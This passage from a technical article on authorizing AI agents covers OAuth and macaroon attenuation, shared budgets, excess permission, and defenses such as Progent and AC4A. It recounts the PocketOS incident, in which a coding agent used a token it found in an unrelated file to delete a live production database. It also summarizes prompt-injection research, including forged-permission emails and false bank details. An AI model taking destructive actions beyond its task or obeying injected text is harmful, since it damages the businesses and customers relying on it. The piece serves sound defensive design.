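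The evidence within the sample is strong, though. The researchers discarded 54 of their tool's 379 alerts after checking them. Their reports to vendors led to nine entries in the public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities, seven of them for open registration. The researchers didn't take over real users' accounts, and they tested complete attacks only in controlled environments.

None of the nine types concerns audience checks or token passthrough, so the study doesn't measure how many servers follow those rules. It also predates the July specification, which deprecates dynamic registration and keeps it only for compatibility with older authorization servers. The first MCP specification, in November 2024, didn't require authentication. The March 2025 version added OAuth, and the June 2025 version made audience checks mandatory. Zhou and colleagues suggest that many developers built just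 enough to make connections work and left the security checks incomplete. That seems plausible, though they inferred it from the servers' behavior rather than from asking the developers.

### Narrowing permission with macaroons

Suppose the buyer now asks the assistant to equip a meeting room for $5,000 in total. The assistant asks the furniture agent to order the tables and chairs, and an electronics agent to order the screen and cables. Neither sub-agent needs all of the assistant's permission. Narrowing permission each time a principal passes it on is called attenuation. Here, it means that a mistake by the furniture agent can't lead to an order for laptops.

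The assistant could use token exchange to get a narrower token for each sub-agent from the sign-in service. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential that its holder can narrow without contacting anyone. It relies on HMAC, a standard function that combines a secret key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can check the code by recomputing it, but nobody without the key can produce the right code for a new message or work out the key from a code.

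The purchasing system issues the macaroon. It picks an identifier, here "grant-581", and a secret key K that it never reveals. The signatures then form a chain:

```text
s0 = HMAC(K,  "grant-581")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "category = furniture")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "time < 17:00")
```

The assistant receives the identifier and the first signature, s0. To narrow the macaroon for the furniture agent, it adds the restriction "category = furniture" and computes a new signature, s1, using s0 as the key. It then gives the furniture agent the identifier, the restriction and s1, but not s0.

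When the furniture agent sends an order, the purchasing system recomputes the chain from K. If the result matches the signature on the macaroon, nobody has changed the restrictions. The system then checks that the order satisfies all of them.

The furniture agent can narrow its permission further by adding a time limit and using s1 to compute s2. But to remove the furniture restriction, it would have to present the identifier with s0, which it never received and can't calculate from s1. Changing "furniture" to "electronics" would also require s0. Adding "category = electronics" as a further restriction wouldn't help, because every restriction must hold and no order could satisfy both.

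A restriction can also depend on a third party. The assistant could require fresh proof from the company's sign-in service that the buyer still works in purchasing. The sign-in service would issue that proof as a second macaroon, valid perhaps for a few minutes, and the furniture agent would present both macaroons together. The purchasing system could verify the proof without contacting the sign-in service.

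Because macaroons depend on a secret key, only the purchasing system can check its own macaroons, though Birgisson and colleagues also outline a public-key version without this drawback. A holder can add only restrictions that the purchasing system is able to check. A basic macaroon also lists restrictions without identifying who added them, so the purchasing system would need some other record to trace an order back through the assistant to the buyer.

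The guarantee also requires that the agent can't use the earlier macaroon. The furniture agent can't recover s0 from s1, but it can read s0 directly if s0 is in a file that both agents can access. The assistant itself still has s0 and all the permission that goes with it. Suppose its developers have it switch to a narrower macaroon before it reads suppliers' emails, but leave the original in the same folder. A prompt injection could then lead it to use the original. Attenuation doesn't limit an agent that still has a wider token, so the application must delete the wider token, keep it where the agent can't reach it, or let it expire. The same applies to token exchange, since the buyer's original token normally stays valid.

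Dantuluri and Sundi tried to measure the benefit of narrowing a sub-agent's permissions. They simulated 2,000 random cases in which an attacker controls a sub-agent, in an invented environment with 8,100 possible actions. When the main agent passed on its own broad token, as common agent frameworks let it do by default, the sub-agent could perform all 8,100 actions. When their software issued a narrowed token for each task, the sub-agent could perform 1.5 actions on average. This difference is largely a result of the setup, since each narrowed token covered only a small sub-task and the broad token covered everything. In a real company, the benefit depends on how precisely someone can specify in advance what the sub-agent needs.

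Macaroons don't solve that problem. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system that chooses an agent's scope based on the meaning of its task, then enforces that scope with macaroons. They note that the choice of scope may depend on a model, while the cryptography only prevents later holders from widening it. If the model mistakenly gives the furniture agent permission to edit suppliers' bank details, the macaroon will allow those edits.

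### A budget shared by several agents

Attenuation also limits each token only relative to the one it came from. Suppose the assistant can spend up to $5,000 and gives each of two sub-agents a macaroon with the same limit. Neither macaroon exceeds the assistant's limit, but together the sub-agents can spend $10,000, and ten sub-agents could spend $50,000.

This assumes the purchasing system adds up what each sub-agent spends. A limit on the size of each order would be even weaker, because a single agent can get around it by splitting a purchase, as with the two $4,500 orders for chairs.

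The assistant could divide the money in advance, with $3,000 for furniture and $2,000 for electronics. This is safe if the purchasing system tracks each share, but it can block reasonable purchases. If the furniture costs $3,200 and the electronics $1,500, the system would refuse the furniture purchase even though the $4,700 total is within the $5,000 budget.

A shared reservation is more flexible. The purchasing system keeps one balance for the buyer's whole request, and a sub-agent must reserve money from it before ordering.

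| Event | Money left |
|---|---|
| The buyer approves the budget | $5,000 |
| The furniture agent reserves $3,200 | $1,800 |
| The electronics agent asks for $2,400 and the system refuses | $1,800 |
| The electronics agent finds a cheaper screen and reserves $1,500 | $300 |
| The furniture supplier cancels, and the system releases the reservation | $3,500 |

The system must check the balance and subtract the amount as a single operation. Otherwise, if the two sub-agents request $3,200 and $2,400 at the same moment, the system could check each request against the full $5,000 balance and approve both, and the company would spend $5,600. Zhou and Zhang report the same condition for Bounded Agents, a system that keeps a session's history and budgets in order to reject forbidden combinations of actions. Its guarantee assumes that it makes admission decisions one at a time.

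If the connection drops after the furniture agent sends an order, the agent can't tell whether the order went through. Each reservation should therefore have its own reference number, so that the purchasing system can recognize a second attempt as the same order. The money should stay reserved until the outcome is clear.

The purchasing system also needs a way to link both sub-agents to their shared budget. Macaroons make this fairly easy, because every macaroon derived from the assistant's keeps the identifier "grant-581", and the system can attach the balance to that identifier. Token exchange has no built-in equivalent, since the standard doesn't closely link the old and new tokens. The sign-in service could add a budget identifier to every token it issues for the request. This should be a top-level claim rather than part of the record of earlier actors, which services aren't allowed to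 use in access decisions.

All this works only if every order against the budget is deducted from the same balance. If the electronics agent can also order through a supplier's website with a company card, the purchasing system won't record that spending.

### Agent identity drafts at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, is considering several proposals for agents. Most are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone may submit and that expire after six months unless updated. Many drafts never become standards, but a draft can influence products long before it is standardized.

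Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), who work at companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, make the broadest proposal in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*. Its third revision, dated July 6, 2026, describes how developers can apply or extend OAuth and existing standards for identifying running software, without defining a new protocol. The IETF's *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* record shows that a working group has since adopted the proposal, which continues under the name draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the text, not that it has approved it. The July revision was meant to become an informational document rather than a standard. In April, before the adoption, Otsuka and colleagues found the proposal's security sections unfinished.

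Two individual drafts address the weaknesses in nested "act" claims. The draft by Prasad and colleagues (dated June 15, 2026, and expiring December 17, 2026) defines six ways to record a chain of actors, which differ in how much of the chain they reveal and whether a service can verify it. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to use the "act" claim in several kinds of token and to state each actor's type, such as an agent or another program. Its first version was due to expire on November 1, 2026.

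Some researchers doubt that extending OAuth will be enough. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, argue that a token's contents are fixed once the authorization server issues it, while agents take actions that nobody listed in advance and delegate to other agents as they go. In their example, a coding agent's request to a ticketing agent on a developer's behalf requires several nested tokens. They would rather treat each delegation as a condition that the service checks at every request, such as "expires in 10 seconds" or "valid only on secure hardware".

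Fixed tokens are less of an obstacle than this suggests, because the purchasing system can accept a fixed token and still check a live balance, as it does with a shared reservation, and the sign-in service can issue tokens that last only a minute. Ibrahim and Li's design adds delegation rules to a company's existing access policies rather than replacing them, so the two approaches could work together. Their objection is stronger when a chain is long or crosses several companies, because each step then needs another exchange and every sign-in service must preserve the history in the same form. Until the IETF settles that form, a company that delegates to outside agents should keep its own record of each exchange, since it can't rely on the next company's tokens to carry the whole chain.

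## Excess permission: access wider than the task

Excess permission is any access an agent has beyond what its task requires. A token can correctly record that the buyer delegated permission to the purchasing assistant and still give the assistant access to far more of the purchasing system than it needs. To measure the excess, a security team can list every operation the agent's credentials allow on each resource, then cross out the ones the task requires.

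Suppose the purchasing system holds 500 supplier records and offers 12 operations on each, such as reading the supplier's details, placing an order, changing the bank details and deleting the record. The assistant's service account may perform all 12 operations on all 500 records, which makes 6,000 pairs of operation and record. The assistant's job is to buy office furniture from 20 approved suppliers. It needs three operations for each supplier (reading the details, reading the price list and placing orders), which makes 60 pairs. The other 5,940 pairs, or 99% of the grant, are excess.

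| What the account may do | Pairs allowed | Excess pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 operations on all 500 records | 6,000 | 5,940 (99%) |
| The 3 needed operations on all 500 records | 1,500 | 1,440 (96%) |
| All 12 operations on the 20 needed records | 240 | 180 (75%) |
| The 3 needed operations on the 20 needed records | 60 | 0 |

The percentage of excess permission is a poor measure of risk. Limiting the account to three operations still leaves 96% of the grant as excess, but the assistant can no longer change anyone's bank details. Limiting it to 20 records gives a lower percentage, but the assistant can still change 20 suppliers' bank details. The percentage also depends on how finely the purchasing system divides its operations, so it is more useful for comparing one account before and after a change than for comparing two systems.

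Counting pairs also leaves out order size, since a $50 order and a $50,000 order from the same supplier use the same pair. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore defines least privilege at several levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, which arguments the tool accepts, how much data it returns to the model and how much authority a sub-agent receives.

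### Why a scope can't name the supplier

The token for the chair order left out both the $5,000 limit and the supplier because a scope names only a kind of operation. A token with the scope "write orders" would cover a $90,000 order from an unapproved supplier as well as a $2,400 order from supplier 417.

The company could define a separate scope for each combination of supplier and price band. With 500 suppliers and ten price bands, that would take 5,000 scopes, and no buyer could make sense of the consent page.

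Zhou and Zhang give an example of a restriction that disappears in this way. A user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the written policy records both the summary and the recipient. But the system then issues a credential that lets the agent send mail without specifying either. The mail service can validate this credential and still deliver the summary to Bob. To preserve the user's restriction, the credentials and checks must allow only what the approved policy allows.

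Ordinary applications also have wider access than their tasks require. *OAuthHub* (2026) analyzed 62 applications from Google's marketplace and examined a random sample of 11 while they were running. The results suggest that Google's scopes are so coarse that applications have to fetch raw data and filter out what they don't need. For closed-source applications, the researchers could observe only part of the traffic.

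### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, an AI code editor, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing changes. The agent found a Railway API token on a developer's machine and used it to delete the production volume, which stored the live database, with a single request to Railway. PocketOS and Railway agree on these events.

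In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, published the next day, PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote that the agent met a credential mismatch during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting a volume. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. According to Crane, PocketOS had created that token only to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of its services, and Railway gave no warning on its site that the token could also delete volumes. The deletion took nine seconds. Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they were deleted too, and the newest backup PocketOS could recover was three months old.

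On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Crane's post criticizes Cursor for safeguards that failed, and Railway for deleting production data without confirmation and for tokens that were "effectively root", meaning they could do anything.

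Abdelwahab gives Railway's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway's API authenticated the request and carried it out, as it would have done for a deployment script. The agent used an account token, the broadest kind Railway issues. Abdelwahab writes that a narrower kind existed, but concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the older API endpoint that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. In *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026), a Railway spokesperson attributed much of the delay in helping PocketOS to a support engineer who believed that someone was already working on the ticket.

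Railway had documented the immediate deletion. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a forum thread about another customer's volume that was deleted on April 13, a Railway employee explained that deletion through the API was permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. The employee quoted a warning to that effect from the API documentation.

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, without checking whether the two environments shared the volume or reading Railway's documentation. It also quoted an instruction never to run destructive git commands (git is a program for managing versions of code) unless the user asked for them, and wrote that it had violated every principle it was given.

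The model's explanation, which journalists called a confession, is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. The model wrote it afterwards, in answer to a question, and a model can give a plausible reason that played no part in its earlier choice. The instruction it quoted also concerned git commands, and deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command, so read literally, the instruction didn't forbid the deletion.

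PocketOS first restored its three-month-old backup, and early reports such as heise online's *AI agent deletes data* covered events only up to that point. On April 27, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab confirms that PocketOS got everything back. On May 1, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that volumes deleted through the API would remain recoverable for 48 hours, the same as those deleted through the dashboard. Railway also began delaying the deletion of backups.

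### Which restriction would have prevented the loss

Railway's *Public API* describes tokens for a whole account, for one workspace and for a single environment within a project. These types limit where a token works, but not which operations it may perform there. Only OAuth tokens, which Railway intends for outside applications, carry permissions that the user approves individually. Crane's claim that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource is therefore only partly right.

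| Restriction | Effect on the April 24 request |
|---|---|
| Token limited to domain changes | Railway refuses the deletion |
| Token limited to the staging environment | Railway refuses, but the token can't manage production domains |
| Token limited to the production environment | Railway deletes the volume |
| Token kept where the agent can't read it | The agent can't send the request with this token |
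| Approval by a person outside the agent's control | Railway waits, and the result depends on that person |
| 48-hour delay before permanent deletion | The volume goes offline, but PocketOS can restore it |
| Instruction to the model not to run destructive commands | None, since a similar instruction was already in place |

A token limited to domain changes would have been the best single restriction. It would have permitted everything PocketOS created the original token for, but it would not have permitted the deletion, whatever the agent's reasons and however it obtained the token. The narrower token types that Abdelwahab mentions might not have helped. Custom domains usually belong to live services, so PocketOS would probably have needed a token for the production environment, which also contained the volume.

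Keeping the token away from the agent would also have saved the volume that day, but a script or a thief with the same token could still have deleted it.

After the incident, dimau asked on Railway's forum, in the thread *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, for a read-only token to give to an agent. Another user replied that Railway had none, and suggested using its MCP server and instructing the agent to ask before destructive actions. Such instructions are the same kind of protection that had failed at PocketOS. The MCP server is the better suggestion because, according to Abdelwahab, it issues short-lived tokens, lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach, and offers only a fixed set of tools.

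### The permissions a task needs depend on the plan

PocketOS could have listed the exact permissions its token needed, because changing domains takes a few known operations. For a broader request, the permissions needed depend on the agent's plan. The assistant, for example, could either reuse an old quote or email three suppliers for new prices, and each plan required different permissions.

Zhou and Zhang express this as a condition on plans. Let g be the goal and q the quality that the user requires. Π_q(g) is the set of plans that reach the goal at that quality, A(π) is the set of permissions that a plan π requires, and G is the set of permissions currently granted. The agent should look for a plan that satisfies:

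```text
π ∈ Π_q(g)   such that   A(π) ⊆ G
```

In words, the plan must be good enough, and every permission it requires must already be in the grant.

Suppose the head of purchasing asks the assistant which of the 20 furniture suppliers delivers late most often. The grant lets the assistant read those suppliers' orders and save a file in the department's folder. Two plans would give an accurate ranking.

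| | Permissions the plan requires, A(π) | Within the grant? |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate locally | Read the 20 suppliers' orders; save a file | Yes |
| Use an outside analysis service | Export the orders of all 500 suppliers; send them to the service; save a file | No |

Under the condition, the assistant would choose the local calculation. Suppose instead that the assistant first chooses the outside service, and the company then uses a program to remove every permission this plan doesn't need. The program would withdraw the right to delete records or change bank details and report that no excess remained. But the company would still have sent its whole order history to another firm to answer a question it could have answered itself.

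If no adequate plan fits the grant, Zhou and Zhang recommend that the agent propose a specific extension, negotiate a reduced result or ask for clarification. If several plans fit, it should compare the access, disclosure, cost and user effort each requires. Sometimes no plan is clearly the narrowest. One might read employees' calendars without sending anything outside the company, while another sends only delivery dates to an outside firm. The company then has to decide which plan is more acceptable.

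Benchmarks of agents' restraint can leave out scenarios in which it is unclear which tool has more privilege. The reviewers who built ToolPrivBench did this, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026). Even when a narrower tool would do, agents often don't choose it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time. The paper attributes this partly to systems that enforce privilege when the agent acts but give the model no information about it while it plans.

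Nobody can predict every step when the task begins, so Zhou and Zhang suggest authorizing a limited exploration first, because finding a plan may take less access than carrying it out. For example, the company could let the assistant read the quote, then decide whether to allow the order once the company knows the supplier and the price.

### Rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that puts this step-by-step narrowing into practice. A policy lists the tool calls an agent may make and sets conditions on their arguments. Ordinary code checks every call against the policy and blocks any that no rule allows. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request alone, then proposes changes as the agent learns more.

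Suppose the buyer asks the assistant to order whatever the office manager requested in Friday's email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The assistant finds that the manager requested eight chairs, so the policy-writing model proposes allowing orders. When the assistant later finds the approved supplier, the model proposes allowing orders only from supplier 417.

An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, checks whether each proposed policy would allow any call that the current one doesn't. Allowing orders adds such calls, so Progent treats the change as an expansion, which needs approval. Limiting orders to supplier 417 adds none, so Progent applies the change automatically. The agent's permissions can't grow without approval, even if text in an email misleads the model that writes the policy.

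Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks on banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. Both the agent and the policy writer used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defense | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no changes | 2.5% |
| Changes allowed, every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A careful person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

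On ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools with names and descriptions closely resembling those of legitimate tools.

These figures measure protection from attack, not excess permission. Shi and colleagues didn't count how many unneeded calls each policy still allowed. They also excluded two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent toward another legitimate hotel, because Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs. The gain depends on the model. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, only 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent, and 0.5% with it.

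The researchers checked whether Progent interfered with legitimate work by measuring the share of user tasks that the agent completed. This share stayed about the same on both benchmarks, with a marginal reduction for some models. The measure doesn't show how many tasks were wrongly blocked, though, because tasks also fail when the model makes a mistake. With a cruder defense that removed whole tools before the agent started, the agent completed fewer tasks and more attacks succeeded. That defense had to allow all uses of a tool or none, whereas Progent can allow a payment to one recipient and block payments to others.

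### Scopes, resources and the task itself

MiniScope starts from the scopes that services already publish. Given a proposed plan, it uses an integer program to decide whether to grant each scope, choosing the set that covers the plan with the lowest total weight. Suppose the assistant plans to read and create orders, and someone has assigned a weight of 1 to "read orders", 3 to "create orders" and 10 to "manage orders", which includes both and also allows deletion. MiniScope would choose the two narrow scopes over the broad one because their weights add up to only 4. According to Zhou and Zhang, MiniScope also keeps reusable credentials away from the agent.

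The quality of the result depends on the plan, the published scopes and the assigned costs. MiniScope couldn't have found a domains-only permission for PocketOS if Railway didn't offer one. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* says that MiniScope's paper doesn't discuss whether the lowest-cost set is unique. If two sets tie, the method needs another criterion to choose between them.

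*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to resources instead of tools. Each application describes its resources as a tree. A permission combines a place in the tree with an action, such as creating orders for supplier 417, and applies to everything below that place. When the agent makes a call, a function supplied by the application works out which permissions the call requires. AC4A subtracts the permissions the agent holds and allows the call only if nothing remains. If the agent may order only from supplier 417 and tries to place a joint order with suppliers 417 and 502, the permission for supplier 502 remains and AC4A refuses the call. For an agent that uses a web browser, AC4A enforces the same permissions by covering the forbidden parts of the page.

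Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A in two case studies, a tic-tac-toe game and a flight booking that used Outlook, Expedia and a payment wallet. An agent allowed to read the June calendar could not read July or add an event in June, and it could not read the credit card until the user allowed that too. Sharma and Grossman triggered these forbidden requests deliberately. They don't report a success rate over a larger set of tasks or how often AC4A blocked legitimate ones. They warn that an application's function may allow too much or too little, and they consider writing and maintaining these functions AC4A's main practical limitation. Permissions last until someone removes them, so an agent allowed to change one meeting could later delete another on the same day.

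PAuth derives permission from the task's wording (*Beyond OAuth*, 2026). Each server reads the user's request and works out the expected call, leaving some values as symbols. If the buyer asks the assistant to accept the quote from supplier 417, the expected call would be one order from that supplier, for whatever total the quote contains. The buyer grants no separate permission, and none remains after the task.

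The researchers tested PAuth on AgentDojo and in a setup where several servers exchanged signed messages over a network. Conventional permissions, which cover kinds of operation, allowed every call they tried that the user's task didn't imply. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* objects to PAuth on the grounds that a request can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt can ask for more than the user intended. PAuth is therefore most convincing for specific requests, since one like "Buy some decent chairs" doesn't specify which order the purchasing system should expect.

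The four systems would handle a limit of $5,000 on orders from supplier 417 differently.

| System | How it could express the limit |
|---|---|
| Progent | A rule on the order tool's supplier and total |
| MiniScope | Only through a scope that already contains the limit |
| AC4A | The supplier as a resource; the amount only by defining "orders up to $5,000" as a separate resource |
| PAuth | Through the user's request, if it states the supplier and the maximum |

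### What approval requests cost and what they add

Each of these systems can also block something the agent legitimately needs, and someone then has to decide whether to extend the permission. Suppose the purchasing assistant handles 40 purchases a week with five tool calls each. Approving every call, at 15 seconds each, would take the buyer 50 minutes a week. The larger danger is approval fatigue, because a buyer who has approved 199 harmless calls may approve the 200th without reading it.

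Progent requests approval much less often, because only 6% of policy changes on AgentDojo were expansions. If the assistant's policy changed 200 times a week and the same proportion held, the buyer would see 12 requests a week.

In the AgentDojo test, the first policy alone cut successful attacks from 39.9 to 2.5 per hundred attempts, before anyone had approved an expansion. When the policy could change and every expansion was approved, one attack per hundred succeeded, and a careful reviewer stopped that one. Automatic approval reasonably approximates complete fatigue, so even a buyer who always clicked "yes" would have kept most of the protection in this test.

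That result depended on the policy-writing model, which usually didn't propose the permissions that attackers wanted. With automatic approval, nothing else would have stopped the permissions from expanding. Shi and colleagues found that attacks aimed directly at the policy writer increased success only marginally, but other attacks might work better. They also assumed a careful reviewer who would never allow payments to unrestricted recipients, so the experiment doesn't show how well a busy employee would do.

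AC4A lets the user choose what happens after it denies the agent access. The agent can ask for permission, look for another way, or propose a permission for the user to confirm. In a fourth mode, called YOLO, a language model grants whatever the agent needs and the agent tries again. Users tired of permission requests have the most reason to choose this mode, but Sharma and Grossman consider it insecure and suitable only for experiments or cases where a log is enough.

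Zhou and Zhang propose fewer, broader approvals with explicit limits. For example, a buyer could approve an order of eight chairs from supplier 417, for at most $2,500, by Friday. The assistant could then check the stock, confirm the price and place the order without asking again, but would need a new approval to change the supplier. When requesting approval, the assistant should also explain what extra access the approval would allow and whether a less intrusive plan exists.

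Separate approval makes the most sense for actions that are rare and hard to reverse. PocketOS may have changed domains often, but it would seldom have needed to delete a production volume, so confirming each deletion by phone would have taken almost no effort. Crane asks for this kind of confirmation, through a channel the agent can't use. Railway's 48-hour delay requires even less attention and also helps when a person approves the wrong deletion. The delay works for stored data because a provider can keep it for two more days. A company can't recall an email that a supplier has already read, so actions like that need to be checked beforehand.

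## Misused permission: when an authorized agent serves the wrong party

An agent with exactly the permissions its task needs can still use them for the wrong person. A confused deputy is a program that uses its legitimate permission for a party who lacks it, because of something that party supplied. The term is older than language models, and the program in the original case did exactly what its programmers wrote.

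### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on which language features customers used in a directory called SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there.

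The company's billing file was in the same directory. One customer learned the file's name and entered it as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, the operating system opened the file, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy considers making the compiler check file names but finds no good rule for it. Customers had sound reasons to send output to other directories, a few might have had legitimate access to SYSX, and the billing file wasn't the only sensitive file there. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission.

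According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and Tymshare, and couldn't specify which one it was using for each file. The engineers added a way to switch between the two, but some programs needed authority from more than two sources. Hardy prefers capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and permit its use. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A customer who couldn't write to the billing file wouldn't have a capability for it, and so couldn't pass one to the compiler.

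### The changed bank details

The purchasing assistant's excess permissions include editing suppliers' bank details. Suppose a thief posing as supplier 417 emails the buyer new bank account details and asks the company to update its records before the next payment. The buyer asks the assistant to deal with the week's supplier emails, and the model calls the tool that edits supplier records. The purchasing system confirms that the credential is genuine and that the service account may edit bank details, then makes the change, so the company's $2,400 payment for the chairs goes to the thief.

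The thief has no permission to edit the record, but the assistant does, just as the compiler could write to a file that the customer couldn't. Capabilities would help less here than at Tymshare, where programmers could decide in advance which authority the compiler would use for each file. The assistant chooses which authority to use as it works, after reading the thief's email. If it already has a capability for supplier 417's bank details, the email may lead it to use that capability. The company would have to withhold the capability until someone with the right to change bank details asked for a change.

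The general argument has three premises:

1. The agent reads text written by people who have no authority over it.
2. Such text can change which tools the model calls and with what arguments.
3. The service checks the credential and its permissions, but not the purpose of the call.

If all three are true, a valid credential doesn't show that anyone entitled to make the decision intended the action. A log entry naming both the assistant and the buyer would correctly record whose permission the assistant used, even though the buyer never wanted the change.

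### Whether the premises hold

An agent that reorders toner could work entirely from the company's own stock records, without reading outsiders' text. But the purchasing assistant has to read suppliers' quotes, and removing instructions from them wouldn't make them safe, because false data can also mislead an agent. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes such attacks and reports critical vulnerabilities in deployed products, including arbitrary clicks in Claude in Chrome and remote code execution in coding agents. The thief's email could likewise contain no instructions, only a new account number at the bottom of an invoice.

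There is strong evidence that text can steer the model. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tested an email assistant whose user had asked only for something like a summary. An attacking model wrote an email meant to make the assistant send a reply, then revised it using feedback from a third model. In each of 150 scenarios, the attacking model had three independent series of up to 15 attempts. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the assistant, the attack succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. Most often, the attacker forged an earlier message in which the user appeared to give permission and quoted it lower in the thread. The best emails also worked unchanged in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

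These rates may overstate the danger to the bank details. The attacking model knew the assistant's instructions, which told the assistant to act without asking whenever action was appropriate, and sending a reply is less alarming than redirecting a payment. Resistance also varies between models. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) summarizes a test of 27 models in which the attacker presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action 60.3% of the time on average, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagship models. A preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro never attempted it. But the premise requires only that text can steer the model, and a thief who fails with one email can send more.

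Better training could lower these rates further. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that it can't remove the problem altogether, because the assistant sometimes has no way to distinguish a genuine request from a forged one. Let p be the probability that the assistant changes the bank details after reading a particular email. If the request is genuine, the assistant wrongly refuses with probability 1 − p. If a thief has produced an identical email, the assistant wrongly complies with probability p. The two error rates always satisfy:

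```text
p + (1 − p) = 1
```

At least one of them must therefore be 50% or more. A more capable model could choose a different p, but couldn't make both errors rare.

The strongest objection, which comes from the paper's own appendix, is that the theorem applies only if the assistant observes exactly the same information in both cases. The proof doesn't establish that such pairs exist in every deployment. Trusted verification can distinguish the two cases. If an employee phones supplier 417 on a number that the company recorded last year, the supplier will confirm a genuine request and deny a forged one. The proof also isn't specific to language models, since a human clerk with the same email and no telephone would face the same choice. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian respond that each kind of verification covers only some claims, while an attacker can keep inventing new contexts. No one is therefore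 likely to eliminate injection for an agent with open-ended work, but a company can protect a particular action by deciding how to verify it.

The premise about what services check is the easiest to change. A purchasing system can check more than the credential, even though it can't observe the purpose of a request. It could refuse any order from an unapproved supplier, or any change of bank details without a record of the phone call. The argument's conclusion holds for a service that checks only whether the account may perform this kind of operation, as the purchasing system did with the thief's request.

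### Assuming that an attacker controls the model

Dantuluri and Sundi argue that an agent system is not secure if its security depends on the model not being hijacked. They propose judging systems by the worst case, in which an attacker writes everything the model outputs. Even then, the agent must not exceed the permission that someone explicitly delegated to it, must be unable to use a stolen credential outside the program that the credential was issued for, and must leave a record that traces each action to its source.

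An instruction to the model can't meet this standard, nor can a second model that reviews the first one's work if the attacker can mislead both. The decision has to come from ordinary code that the agent can't alter. Mellafe Zuvic adds that the rules must not come from a model's output at any stage. If the assistant could add to the list of verified bank accounts, the thief would only need to persuade it to do that first.

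The standard lets a company work out its maximum loss without predicting the model's behavior. Suppose the assistant has a total budget of $5,000 and only the permissions it needs to order from its 20 approved suppliers. An attacker who controls the model can't change bank details, order from anyone else or exceed the budget.

The attacker can still do a lot of harm. If one of the 20 suppliers wrote the injected text, the assistant might spend the whole $5,000 on chairs nobody needs, or buy the right chairs at twice the usual price. It might also copy a competitor's prices into the notes on an order. All of these acts are within the assistant's permission, so a system that allowed them would still meet the standard.

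Dantuluri and Sundi define a confused deputy as an agent that has authority for an action but uses it in a way nobody intended. That definition covers the unwanted chairs, but their goal is only to keep the agent within its delegated authority. They report that their software blocked a confused deputy, but they don't describe the scenario. If the blocked action was outside the agent's permission, the test doesn't show that the software prevents an agent from misusing the permission it has.

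Companies already give employees permissions that they could misuse. Shajari (2026) points out in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* that professional judgment, supervision, separation of duties and the prospect of losing a job all restrain employees who have formal permission. Some of these restraints can become technical controls. For example, a system can enforce separation of duties by requiring someone else to approve an order. But a model has no job to lose, and a company can't assume that it will recognize an exceptional case and hold back.

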